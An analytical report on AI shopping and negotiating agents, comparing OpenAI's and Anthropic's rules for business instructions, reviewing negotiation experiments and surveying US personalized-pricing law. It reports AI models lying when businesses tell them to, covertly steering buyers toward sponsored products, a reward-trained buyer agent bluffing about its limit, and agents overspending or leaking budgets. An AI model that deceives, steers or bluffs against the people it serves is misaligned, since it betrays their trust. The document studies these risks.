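- The seller wants a sale at a high price, or a sale of whatever has the highest margin.
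- The platform that hosts the agent wants fees and advertising income, and wants the buyer to come back.
- The sponsor wants the agent to recommend its product.
- The company that trained the model earns money from the businesses that use it.
- The buyer wants a suitable product at a low price.

One firm can have several of these roles. Amazon sells its own goods, hosts other sellers, sells advertising and trains some of the models behind its assistant.

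The interests of the shop, the platform and the shopper often align. If a shopper asks whether a charger fits their phone, for example, a true answer may benefit all three. Their interests conflict mainly over price and which product the agent recommends.

### Four agents and two chairs

Suppose a buyer is choosing between a plain chair for $70 and a padded chair for $90. The buyer values the plain chair at $100 and the padded one at $105, and so would gain $30 by buying the plain chair and $15 by buying the padded one. The table compares four agents that could advise the buyer, with invented but plausible fees.

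| | Shop's own agent | Marketplace's assistant | Buyer's agent on commission | Buyer's agent on a flat fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives the instructions | The shop | The marketplace | The buyer and the agent's provider | The buyer and the agent's provider |
| Who pays | The shop | Sellers (10% of the price) and a sponsor ($5 per padded chair) | The seller (5% of the price) | The buyer ($3) |
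| What the buyer probably believes | It works for the shop | It works for me | It works for me | It works for me |
| Firm's earnings from the plain chair | $10 | $7 | $3.50 | $3 |
| Firm's earnings from the padded chair | $25 | $14 | $4.50 | $3 |

Three of the four firms earn more if the buyer picks the padded chair. The shop's agent is the least likely to mislead anyone about this, because people know shops want to sell things. The buyer may trust the other two for the wrong reasons.

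A commission also gives the agent's provider little reason to bargain. If the agent talks the seller of the plain chair down by $10, the buyer saves $10 and the provider loses 50 cents. The provider earns nothing if the buyer buys no chair, even when that would be the best decision.

With the flat fee, the provider earns the same whichever chair the buyer picks. A buyer who pays $3 and buys the plain chair ends up $27 better off, while a buyer steered to the padded one by a free assistant ends up $15 better off. But someone who would have chosen the plain chair anyway has wasted $3. A flat fee also doesn't reward effort, because checking 20 shops takes more computing power than checking two and the fee is the same.

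Shahidi and colleagues point out that human agents often charge a percentage of the transaction, while software costs almost nothing to copy and has no financial motive of its own. They therefore expect AI agents to be cheaper, and some to be free and funded by advertising. A conflict of interest can still arise, because the firm that trains and instructs the software has a financial motive. If the buyer installs a free agent funded by advertisers, the firm behind it has much the same incentives as a marketplace that runs its own assistant.

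An agent provided by the platform has been called a "bowling-shoe" agent, because customers borrow it on the premises, like bowling shoes at an alley. It is easier to use than an agent that buyers bring themselves and has better access to the platform's data, but the platform can use it to steer buyers and may leave out options sold elsewhere.

Conflicts of interest matter more when the agent can also complete the purchase, as Rothschild notes. If the agent only recommends the padded chair, the buyer can still look around, but if it has permission to buy, the buyer may find out about the other chair only after paying.

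### What the law expects of an agent

In law, an agent is someone who agrees to act on another person's behalf and under that person's control. The relationship is fiduciary, which means that the agent has to put the principal's interests ahead of its own within the job it has taken on. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of US agency law sets out duties that would matter a great deal to a buyer:

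- Loyalty. The agent can't work for the other side or accept payment from it without the principal's consent.
- Confidentiality. An agent who knows that the buyer would pay $100 can't pass this on to the seller or use it for its own benefit.
- Disclosure. The agent has to tell the principal about facts that matter to the purchase, including its own conflicts of interest, such as a sponsor's $5.

An agent can serve both sides if both know and agree, but then it can't fully represent either. Suppose one agent knows that the buyer would pay $100 for a chair and that the seller would accept $40. Advising the buyer to offer $45 uses the seller's secret, and advising the seller to hold out for $95 uses the buyer's. Human agents in this position usually keep both figures to themselves and stop giving advice on price. Several US states don't let one real estate agent represent both the buyer and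 the seller of a home.

An AI agent is not an agent in this legal sense, because the 2006 restatement treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it. Any duties therefore belong to the firm behind it, and they arise only if that firm has agreed to act for the buyer. A shop that runs a chatbot has not agreed to this. A marketplace will usually state in its terms that it hasn't either, though courts also look at how the parties behave.

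### The mistake home buyers made

For much of the 20th century, the real estate agent who showed homes to an American buyer usually represented the seller legally. In a 1983 Federal Trade Commission study, however, about seven in ten buyers believed that this agent represented them. If a buyer told a seller's agent "we could go $10,000 higher", the agent had a duty to tell the seller.

States later required real estate agents to disclose whom they worked for, and more buyers hired their own agents. Sellers still commonly paid those agents a percentage of the sale price, so the agents earned more when their buyers paid more. Since August 2024, under a legal settlement by the National Association of Realtors, most American buyers sign a written agreement on their agent's pay before touring a home.

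Legal duties don't fully remove the effect of how agents are paid. In a 2008 paper, Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson compared homes that Chicago-area estate agents sold for clients with homes the agents owned. The agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer, after adjusting for the homes' characteristics. An agent who keeps 1.5% of the price earns only $150 more by selling a client's home for an extra $10,000, which is little reward for extra weeks of work. Some of the difference may also arise because agents own homes that are better in ways the data missed. But the agents owed their clients loyalty, and this duty apparently did not make them as patient with a client's home as with their own.

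### Should the firms behind AI assistants owe buyers loyalty?

In 2016 the legal scholar Jack Balkin argued that online companies should owe their users duties similar to those of doctors and lawyers, because users have to trust the companies with personal information and can't check how they use it. The argument applies well to shopping assistants, which can't give good advice without learning what the buyer needs, and those needs can reveal what the buyer would pay. Buyers are also bad at noticing when advice is biased, as the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues showed, so they may not know that they need to bargain for better terms.

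One objection to making the agent loyal to buyers is the cost to the marketplace. In the chair example, the marketplace would give up $7 each time it recommended the plain chair instead of the padded one, and it could also face lawsuits. It might then charge for the assistant or withdraw it, which would hurt people who only wanted to know whether a charger fits. Lina Khan and David Pozen argued in 2019 that companies that depend on advertising also have duties to their shareholders, which makes loyalty to users hard to reconcile with their business.

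A duty of loyalty can also be vague. The padded chair is worth $5 more to the buyer, so an assistant that recommends it can reply that the buyer asked for comfort. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of home buyers, who may care about commuting time, schools, safety, style and resale value, and can't fully describe what they want. A court would struggle to tell a disloyal recommendation from an honest mistake. Duties of confidentiality and disclosure would be easier to enforce than a general duty to act in the buyer's best interests, because a court wouldn't have to decide which chair was best to find that an assistant had passed on the buyer's limit or taken a secret payment.

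Sellers can also object that they have a right to bargain hard. If a shop's own agent owed loyalty to the buyer, it would have to reveal that the shop would accept $40 for a $100 chair. No shop would use such an agent, and human salespeople have no such duty. This is a good reason not to impose a duty of loyalty on an agent that openly works for the seller. It doesn't justify exempting a marketplace that invites shoppers to confide in an assistant and then uses what they say against them. The case for a duty is strongest for such a marketplace, because it can avoid the duty by disclosing whom the assistant works for.

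### What model developers let a business order

Most shops rent a model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Both companies publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave, and train the models on these principles.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks OpenAI's own fixed rules first, then instructions from the developer (the business that builds a product on the model), then those from the user. In a shop's chatbot, the shop is the developer and the shopper is the user, so the shop's instructions prevail when the two conflict. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model should comply when a store tells it not to bring up competitors and to steer shoppers toward the store's own products. In another, the model should refuse when a shopper tells a car-selling chatbot to ignore its instructions and sell a car for $1.

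OpenAI gives businesses this freedom partly because it expects those that restrict users too much to lose customers. It also says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it doesn't want to decide moral questions for everyone by training models to judge which instructions deserve to be followed. The argument about losing customers works for restrictions that shoppers notice, such as a chatbot's refusal to discuss other shops, but is much weaker for steering, which most people in the book experiment didn't notice.

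By contrast, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) counts both the business, called the operator, and the user as principals of Anthropic's models. A shop's Claude-based sales agent therefore has both the shop and the shopper as principals. This resembles an estate agent representing both sides, except that nobody has asked the shopper to agree to it. If the shopper sends a buyer agent instead, that agent would normally be a third party, whose interests Claude should consider but whose instructions it need not follow.

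Operators can make reasonable product decisions without explaining them. However, Anthropic wants Claude to put ethics, including honesty, above helpfulness to operators and users in most conflicts. An operator can restrict what Claude does for users but can't turn it against their basic interests.

The table applies both documents to three orders that a shop might give.

| Order from the shop | OpenAI's models | Anthropic's models |
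|---|---|---|
| Don't reveal that we would accept $40 | Should obey | Should obey |
| Find out the buyer's budget | Should obey | Should obey, if they can do it honestly |
| Tell the buyer that someone else has offered $95 | May obey an explicit order, unless the law or another rule forbids it | Should refuse |

### Keeping the price floor secret

OpenAI wants its models to keep a developer's instructions, such as a shop's price floor, private by default, and to refuse to answer questions about them rather than lie. But if the shop has explicitly marked the floor as confidential and a buyer keeps trying to trick the model into revealing it, OpenAI allows the model to lie as a last resort.

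This exception addresses the worry that a persistent buyer can learn a secret one small answer at a time. If the floor is a whole number of dollars from $40 to $100, a buyer can find it with six truthful answers to questions like "Would you take less than $70?" But a model can also protect the floor by declining all such questions, so a shop should rarely need it to lie.

A shop can also secretly instruct its agent to be warm. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company tells its customer-service bot that it can't give refunds and should use empathetic language when it refuses. The bot is allowed to tell customers about the refund rule, but not about the instruction to sound empathetic. A shopper therefore can't find out by asking the agent whether the shop told it to be warm.

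### Finding out the budget

Neither company stops a sales agent from asking about a buyer's budget, which the agent often needs to know to give useful advice. They differ on what the agent may do when asking openly doesn't work. OpenAI tells its models not to pursue hidden goals unless someone with the authority to instruct them explicitly does so. A shop that writes "work out the most this customer would pay, without letting on" has given such an instruction.

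Anthropic's emphasis on honesty leaves less room for this. A Claude-based agent could ask "How much would you like to spend?" without explaining why. But it should not claim that the answer is only for finding a suitable chair if it knows the shop will also use the answer to set the price.

But the agent may have no information about how the shop uses the conversation. A shop can have one model chat honestly with the buyer and another program read the transcript and estimate what the buyer would pay, as Alavi and Nozari did in the headphone experiment. Even if the first model follows every rule on honesty, the buyer has still given the shop the information. Rules for a model's behavior in conversation can't prevent this, because the shop decides where the transcript goes.

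### Inventing a rival bidder

OpenAI tells its models not to lie by default, but a business can override this with an explicit instruction. In one example, a company wants to hide that its chatbot runs on GPT-4. If a user asks, the model should say it isn't sure. OpenAI says a model should comply with such requests "without trying to police the truth", but warns that a business that uses this to mislead people may be breaking OpenAI's usage policies.

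An order to invent a bidder is more harmful than an order to hide a supplier's name, and other parts of the document support refusal. OpenAI requires its models to comply with applicable law, a rule businesses can't override, and commits to not letting anyone use them for targeted or large-scale manipulation. But the document gives no example that settles how a model should weigh these rules against an explicit order to tell a sales lie.

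A shop that wants an OpenAI model to lie would at least have to order it explicitly, because "Get the highest price you can" doesn't permit the model to invent a bidder. The order to lie would then be in writing, where an investigator or a court could later find it.

OpenAI has revised the *Model Spec* twice since the October 2025 version, in December 2025 and August 2026. Its *Model Release Notes* describe the revisions as mainly about teenagers, false premises in users' questions and clarity about what a model can do. They mention no change to the rules on lying or to the authority of businesses. In March 2026, OpenAI still described truthfulness as a default that explicit instructions can override.

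The invented bidder conflicts with Claude's commitment to honesty, which outranks an operator's wishes. Askell and colleagues also treat false urgency as manipulation that operators can't order. thezvi's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes another rule, which forbids Claude to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. That rule would cost some sellers money if customers still react as badly to a declared chatbot as they did in the 2019 sales-call experiment.

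### The developer's own interests

OpenAI forbids its models to pursue sales for OpenAI or any other model provider as a goal, but it allows a shop to give its chatbot the goal of increasing the shop's revenue. In OpenAI's example, a user on the free version of ChatGPT who is short of money asks about upgrading, and the model should say that the free plan may well be enough. A shop's chatbot has no matching duty to recommend the plain chair.

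OpenAI also promises that it won't use hidden instructions to make ChatGPT less objective. It encourages businesses that build on its models to follow similar principles but doesn't require them to. Someone who asks ChatGPT about chairs therefore has assurances that someone who asks a shop's chatbot may not have, even if both chatbots use the same model.

### How models behave when interests conflict

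Both companies acknowledge that their models sometimes depart from the published principles. In the customer-service tests described earlier, models lied far more often when the business using them told them to. The recent OpenAI and Anthropic models almost never lied without that instruction, so a shop that uses one of them has little reason to expect lies it didn't ask for.

A rule against lying does little to prevent steering, because a model can favor a sponsor without saying anything false. In the book experiment, models from all five developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promoted the sponsored books, and their success did not differ significantly. The experiment therefore gives no sign that Anthropic's stricter position on honesty made its model less effective at promoting a sponsor's products.

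### Obedient or fair

A model's obedience to the business that deploys it is separate from its fairness to the buyer. When selling a chair that cost the shop $40, a fair agent may open at $120, refuse to reveal the lowest price the shop would accept, and try to get $95. It may not invent facts, pretend to work for the buyer, or use a false promise to learn the buyer's budget. An agent that does any of these three things because the shop told it to is obedient but unfair. An agent that reveals the shop's lowest price because a buyer tells it a sad story has failed the shop and has not been especially fair to other customers.

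Most tests of whether models follow their developers' rules don't separate rules that protect the shopper from rules that favor the shop. OpenAI has published a set of test scenarios for the *Model Spec* and reports that newer models comply with it better than older ones. This helps shoppers where the rules protect users, such as the rule against lying unless explicitly ordered to. But the rules also tell the model to put the shop's instructions above the shopper's, so a model can score higher partly by serving the shop more reliably.

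## Does it help buyers to have an agent of their own?

Stronger buyer agents get lower prices than weaker ones, at least when the seller is also an AI agent. It is less clear whether an agent gets a lower price than its user could, because the experiments below compare agents with one another, not with people shopping for themselves. An agent can also overspend or reveal how much its user would pay.

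### What an agent could do for a buyer

An agent can check more shops than a person would. Suppose shops' prices for the same chair are spread evenly between $60 and $100. A buyer who visits one shop pays $80 on average. The lowest of three prices averages $70, and the lowest of 19 averages $62. An agent that checks 19 shops therefore saves $18 on average for someone who would have bought from the first shop, but only $8 for someone who would have checked three.

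Shahidi and colleagues also expect agents to bargain for longer, because bargaining uses computing power rather than a person's time. An agent could negotiate with many landlords at once, and could start in January on a rental for the summer of the following year. They think agents will be hard to sway with uninformative advertising. Agents should also avoid contracts that profit from people's mistakes, such as a phone plan that doesn't match the customer's usage.

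In principle, an agent also feels no embarrassment about asking for a discount, and it never has to mention the buyer's limit.

### Anthropic's office marketplace

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a one-week market, held in December 2025, in which AI agents bought and sold the belongings of Anthropic employees. The 69 participants each had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to bargain. The agents then posted listings on Slack, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later met to hand over the goods.

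Anthropic secretly ran three more copies of the market. In two of the four markets, including the one that counted, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest.

For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Both differences were statistically significant and large relative to the market's median price of $12. In one case, a Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38, while an Opus agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. Anthropic warns that the estimates could be too high if Opus agents were also better at choosing which deals to pursue.

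The effects of a better buyer's agent and a better seller's agent nearly cancel out. If both sides switched from Haiku to Opus, the estimates imply that the price would rise by only 23 cents. Buyers may therefore need better agents just to keep up with sellers.

Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent, Haiku, didn't notice their disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the ratings averaged 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. But if one end of the scale meant "unfair to the buyer" and the other "unfair to the seller", the ratings of Haiku's bad purchases and bad sales would cancel out.

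The rankings are better evidence. Participants saw what their agents had bought and sold in all four markets and ranked the results. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku one. That difference could easily be chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a real preference for Opus. A shopper with one agent would find it even harder to notice a bad deal, because there would be nothing to compare it with.

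Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. Buyers who asked for this paid an estimated 56 cents more per item, which could easily be due to chance. Anthropic notes that this seems to conflict with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people's instructions affected how well their agents performed.

The participants were volunteers from an AI company, trading mostly cheap things with colleagues. Anthropic did not try to make the market competitive, and a retailer's agent would have more reason to exploit a weak opponent. The experiment also had no comparison group of employees who haggled for themselves.

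### Overspending and broken budgets

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested agents on larger purchases. They collected 100 real products, including electronics, vehicles and homes, and had nine models negotiate over 50 of them as both buyer and seller. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price.

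When the buyer and seller both used DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models, the buyer got an average discount of 6.1%. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, the discount fell to 3.0%, and the average payment rose by about 2%, which would be $600 on a $30,000 car.

The seller's model affected the discount more than the buyer's model did. With a GPT-3.5 seller, the best and worst buyers' discounts differed by only 2.6 percentage points. With a GPT-3.5 buyer, discounts differed by up to 14.9 points depending on the seller's model. In Anthropic's market, by contrast, a better model helped buyers and sellers about equally, so it is unclear how much a buyer generally gains from a better agent.

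Some agents went over budget: Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-7B in about 12% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 6% and OpenAI's o3 in 3%. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) gives an example in which a buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000, and the agent bought it for $900. Ordinary software that blocks payments above a limit would prevent this. Choosing a newer model isn't enough, because in the training experiment below some newer models almost never offered more than their limit, but others often did.

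When the budget was generous, some of the weaker models paid more than the retail price. This often happened after the seller asked about the budget and the buyer agent revealed it, despite instructions to do so only if necessary. The seller then based its price on that figure.

Agents with bigger budgets also tended to accept any price within the budget, and average discounts differed by nearly 9 points between budget levels. Part of that difference arises because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can buy only at a discount. But the transcripts suggest it would be prudent to give an agent a budget no higher than the price a well-informed buyer would expect to pay.

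Jiaxin Pei, one of the researchers, told Stanford HAI that people should perhaps use shopping agents only to search for information. The study's models are now old, but the advice fits the evidence on search better than the evidence on bargaining.

### Training an agent to bargain

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer agent in much the same way as the Qwen3 seller described earlier. A verifiable reward is one that a program can calculate from the outcome, without asking people to rate the conversation. Here it was the buyer's share of the gains from trade:

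(buyer's limit − price) ÷ (buyer's limit − seller's cost)

If the buyer's limit was $100, the seller's cost was $40 and the price was $55, the reward was 45/60, or 0.75. Walking away scored 0, and offering more than the limit scored −1. If the seller's cost was above the buyer's limit, any deal had a negative score, so the agent had a reason to leave.

The researchers trained the buyer's agent on 802 Amazon products, with another copy of Qwen3 as the seller. At first, the agent made opening offers close to its limit. It soon learned to open very low, but many negotiations failed. It then raised its opening offers a little and closed more deals. Finally, it lowered them again but negotiated for longer, and still reached a deal about 90% of the time.

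The next table shows results for 128 new products. The last column converts the buyer's share of the gains into a price for the chair that costs the seller $40 and is worth $100 to the buyer.

| Seller | Buyer agent | Deals closed | Buyer's share of gains, per deal | Equivalent chair price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Qwen3, untrained | 73% | 24% | $86 |
| Qwen3 | GPT-5.4 | 92% | 44% | $74 |
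| Qwen3 | Qwen3, trained | 92% | 84% | $50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3, untrained | 61% | 4% | $98 |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | 91% | 18% | $89 |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3, trained | 75% | 41% | $76 |

Training also cut the rate of offers above the limit from about 10% to 0.1%. GPT-5.4, at its high reasoning setting, made no such offers in the main test.

The results against the GPT-5.4 seller are more informative, because the trained agent had never practiced against it. The agent's advantage was smaller, and it lost a quarter of the possible deals. The paper gives 41% as both its average share per completed deal and its average over all negotiations, which can't both be right because some negotiations failed. If the table's per-deal figure is correct, the average including failures would be about 31%, compared with 17% for GPT-5.4 as the buyer's agent. The trained agent would still be well ahead, but a buyer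 who badly wants a particular item might prefer GPT-5.4, which closes 91% of deals.

Some of the savings came from bluffing. In one negotiation, the agent could spend up to $56 on a beauty product listed at $70. It offered $10, then $25, then $30, and said it could "go no higher". The seller accepted. The untrained model had opened at $50 and then offered the full $56. A reward based only on price gives neither buyers' nor sellers' agents a reason to be honest.

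Liu and colleagues also tested whether sellers could pressure the agents. GPT-5.4's share of the gains fell only from 44% to 42% when the seller begged, although they argue that general-purpose models suffer from "artificial empathy" towards such sellers. Its share fell to 14% against an insulting seller, but that seller may also have conceded less, so the result doesn't show that the insults themselves influenced GPT-5.4. Against a seller instructed to refuse nearly every offer, the trained agent got 13% of the gains and GPT-5.4 got less than 2%.

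All of these sellers were language models told to negotiate. If a shop had a fixed price, even a well-trained agent could only compare that shop with others.

### What the agent has to know about its buyer

An agent that knows little about its user can buy the wrong thing. In Anthropic's market, an agent bought one employee a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. It had guessed his taste correctly, but it hadn't learned from a short interview that he had one.

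The more a buyer tells an agent, the more the agent may reveal, because what it has been told affects the questions it asks and the products it considers. In the headphone experiment, agents revealed buyers' limits this way even when the description contained no dollar figure.

Alavi and Nozari propose three defenses and leave testing them to later work. Each gives up some personalization.

| Defense | How it would work | What the buyer loses | What a seller could still use |
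|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous go-between | A separate system turns "a consultant who flies every week" into "comfortable noise-canceling headphones" before contacting the seller | Advice that depends on the buyer's circumstances | The needs themselves, since strong noise cancellation rules out the cheapest models |
| Rotating profiles | The agent presents itself as a different kind of customer in each session | Suitable recommendations, and any benefit from the shop remembering past purchases | A card or delivery address that links the sessions |
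| Pooling buyers | One service shops for many people, so no seller can link a conversation to a person | Service that builds on the buyer's history with a shop | Whatever the agent reveals in a conversation, if the seller can change the price before it ends |

The version of the experiment that comes closest to testing the go-between left words about money out of the descriptions, and this reduced the leak only slightly. But those descriptions still included the buyers' jobs, homes and hobbies, which a generic request would leave out. The go-between would also have the full description, so the buyer would have to trust whoever runs it.

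Besides hiding the buyer, rotating profiles could get them a lower price. If a shop quotes different prices to a student and an audiophile, an agent could pose as both and take the lower one. Sellers would then have less reason to believe any profile, which would make personalized pricing less profitable. Real students would also find it harder to get a lower price.

Even a perfect defense wouldn't help every buyer, because a seller with rough information about buyers may offer discounts to those who would pay less. A loyal agent might therefore disclose that its user has a small budget but withhold that information if the budget is large. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to be selective in this way, though sellers could learn to treat silence as a sign that a buyer would pay more.

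When many shops sell the same item, an agent may protect a buyer better by comparing prices than by hiding the most the buyer would pay. Once the agent has found a chair for $62, another seller gains little from learning that the buyer would otherwise have paid $100. Comparing prices protects the buyer less when the item is custom-made or the buyer is in a hurry, which is also when revealing that limit costs the buyer most.

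A buyer's agent could also compare published prices and product details without chatting to the seller's agent. It could then avoid sharing its description of the user, although its searches on a shop's website would still reveal something about them.

### Buyer agents on sale in late 2026

Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) advertises an agent, Muse, that users can have "negotiate on their behalf", for example to sell a car for more or lower a bill. Muse launched in the United States in September. It can open a browser, fill in forms and keep working after the user closes the app, but it asks for approval before buying anything.

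OpenAI's agents, called Dots, are closer to comparison shoppers. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, published on December 2, describes a Dot that notices an internet bill has gone up and looks for a better deal. Another finds that a TV the user recently bought is now $300 cheaper, checks the store's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Neither example involves haggling. A price-match refund is a safe way to save money because it depends on the store's policy and price, not on what the user would have paid.

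Dots agents can also pay for purchases. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a payment system in November, initially for US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro. Every purchase goes through a security check. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, reports that users see the items and the total before they approve. OpenAI expects people to delegate more over time.

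Requiring the user's approval would have stopped the $900 iPhone purchase, if the user was paying attention. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta's executives worry people will approve requests by reflex if they get too many. Approval also does little to prevent a purchase that is within budget but $5 more than a better agent would have got, because the user doesn't see the lower price. I found no public test of the prices that Muse or Dots obtain.

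These agents also learn a great deal about their users. Meta, whose main business is advertising, says it keeps conversations with Muse away from its advertising systems. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026) points out that this is a policy and not a technical barrier. Meta plans a confidential version whose workspace the company can't see into.

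### Who gets a good agent?

Muse has a free version and plans at $20 and $100 a month, and Meta expects most people to use the free version, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*. OpenAI offers Dots on its paid plans. It is unknown whether people on the more expensive plans get better prices on what they buy.

If they do, a monthly fee will suit people who spend a lot. Suppose a $20 plan saves 2% on negotiated purchases, as the stronger buyers did in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. The user would have to negotiate more than $1,000 of purchases a month to save more than the fee. If the plan saved $2.45 per item, Anthropic's figure, it would take nine purchases a month. Someone who buys less would be better off with the free agent, but would pay slightly more for each negotiated purchase than a subscriber would.

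Shahidi and colleagues think the gap could also narrow. If extra computing power soon stops improving the results, companies may give good agents away and earn money from advertising or other products. If extra computing power keeps helping, agents could cost more when more money is at stake. A free agent that depends on advertisers may have the conflicts of interest described earlier.

Errors could also harm poorer users more. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, agents exceeded a buyer's budget only when it was below the retail price. Someone with $500 in the bank is more likely to set such a budget and less able to absorb the overspending.

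People without agents might benefit from other people's agents. If a shop has to charge everyone the same price, agents that compare shops will push that price down for all its customers. But if the shop can recognize agents, it can offer them a low price and charge more to people without one, who are less likely to buy elsewhere.

### How sellers can respond

Many economists expected the internet to make shops' prices converge, because it made them so easy to compare. Shahidi and colleagues note that this largely didn't happen. One reason is that sellers can make prices harder to compare. In a 2009 paper, Glenn Ellison and Sara Fisher Ellison studied shops that sold computer memory through a price-comparison site. The shops advertised a cheap, low-quality product to reach the top of the list, then tried to sell visitors a better one.

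An agent that reads every page should be harder to fool with fees or fine print than a tired shopper. Sellers can respond by giving each shop a slightly different version of a product, or by quoting prices only in chat. If they quoted only in chat, getting the 19 prices in the chair example would take 19 conversations, and each seller could learn something about the buyer before naming a price.

Better search can also raise prices without any deception. If an agent finds exactly the right chair, its user is happier but less willing to switch to another, so the seller can charge more. The user may still be better off, because a better chair can be worth the higher price.

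Sellers can also keep agents out. Steele reports that some retailers and service providers ban them, and OpenAI says websites that want to accept its wallet must make sure they don't accidentally block agents. Shahidi and colleagues describe how Cloudflare, a company that manages web traffic, lets websites charge software for reading their pages. If shops charged buyers' agents this way, each extra price comparison would cost money.

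A shop that lets a buyer's agent in can still limit which products the agent can choose from. *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It* (Manic, 2026) reports that Walmart decides which products are available to Muse, and that neither shoppers nor sellers can see how Walmart ranks them. Even an agent that acted only in its user's interest would then pick the best item from the store's list.

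## What does the law demand of a seller who prices through conversation?

In most places, a store may charge one shopper more than another for the same thing. The law mainly limits what the store can hide or misstate, although a few new American laws also ban some personalized prices.

Suppose a shopper tells an online store's chatbot that her fridge broke today, and it quotes her $860 for a new one. An hour earlier, it quoted another customer $800 for the same model, and the store's software added the $60 because of what she said. Few of the rules below would apply if the price had gone up for everyone in the meantime, or if same-day delivery cost the store an extra $60. The shopper can't tell which of these happened, because she sees only the $860.

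### Federal law in the United States

No federal statute specifically addresses personalized prices for ordinary consumer goods. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026), published on August 19, explains how the agency would apply that ban. The commissioners approved the draft 2–0 and took comments until September 25, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Personalized Pricing Raises the Stakes for Ad Practices and Consumer Privacy*.

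The FTC says it can't prohibit personalized pricing outright because Congress hasn't given it that authority. It has to show that a particular practice is deceptive or unfair. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the purchase. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

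According to the draft, shoppers who look at a product page usually assume that everyone else sees the same price. If a store personalizes the price without telling them, they don't know that they could avoid a higher price by going elsewhere or browsing privately. The FTC adds that any benefits of personalized pricing would remain if stores disclosed it.

When shoppers expect a uniform price, the store should therefore clearly disclose that it personalized the price, on what basis, and what types of data it used. Calling a price "specially selected" would probably be misleading. In the fridge case, an adequate notice might read, "We raised this price because you told our assistant that your fridge broke."

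The case resembles several of the FTC's examples of prices that would raise concerns without adequate disclosure. In one, a hotel charges a guest more because it believes the guest is traveling to a funeral. In another, a ride-hailing company charges more for a trip to a medical facility because the passenger seems to have a life-threatening emergency.

If the store discloses the reason, the draft may not help the shopper further, because the FTC takes no position on whether a fully disclosed personalized price can still be unfair. The privacy group EPIC and other consumer organizations have urged the agency to treat personalized pricing itself as unfair.

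The draft also isn't binding, so the FTC would have to prove in each case that the store broke an existing law. And the agency accepts that personalized prices are normal in some markets, so a store whose chatbot openly invites customers to haggle could argue that nobody expects everyone to pay the same.

Congress has not passed a law on the subject, but the Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing, "Your Data, Their Profit", on August 4, 2026. Witnesses emphasized that these practices are hard for consumers and regulators to detect, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026). The organization counted more than 100 state and federal bills on data-driven pricing in 2026.

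### New York's notice

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act has been in effect since November 10, 2025. A business that uses an algorithm and a consumer's personal data to set a price must display the sentence "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". The state can seek up to $1,000 per violation, and the law survived a free-speech challenge by the National Retail Federation, according to Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026).

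If the shopper lives in New York, the store probably has to show her this sentence. But it doesn't have to tell her that the price went up, by how much, or that her remark about the fridge was the reason. She might assume the store used her address to calculate a delivery charge. The FTC's draft calls for more than New York law does.

New York's legislature passed a much stricter bill, the One Fair Price Act, on June 4, 2026. It would ban businesses from using an algorithm and personal data to offer customers different prices for the same goods, with exceptions such as qualifying discounts. Fines would be up to $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for each later one. The bill had not reached the governor by September 2, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*.

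### Three states with bans

Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey each enacted a ban in 2026, but they chose different products and dates.

| State law | What it covers | In effect | Does it cover the fridge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, disclosure | Prices that an algorithm sets using personal data | November 10, 2025 | Probably, but it requires only a notice |
| Maryland, ban | Higher personalized prices for untaxed food at large food stores and delivery services | October 1, 2026 | No |
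| Connecticut, ban | Most personalized prices at retailers and food delivery services | July 1, 2027 | Probably, from that date |
| New Jersey, ban | Personalized prices for groceries and household supplies | August 1, 2027 | No |

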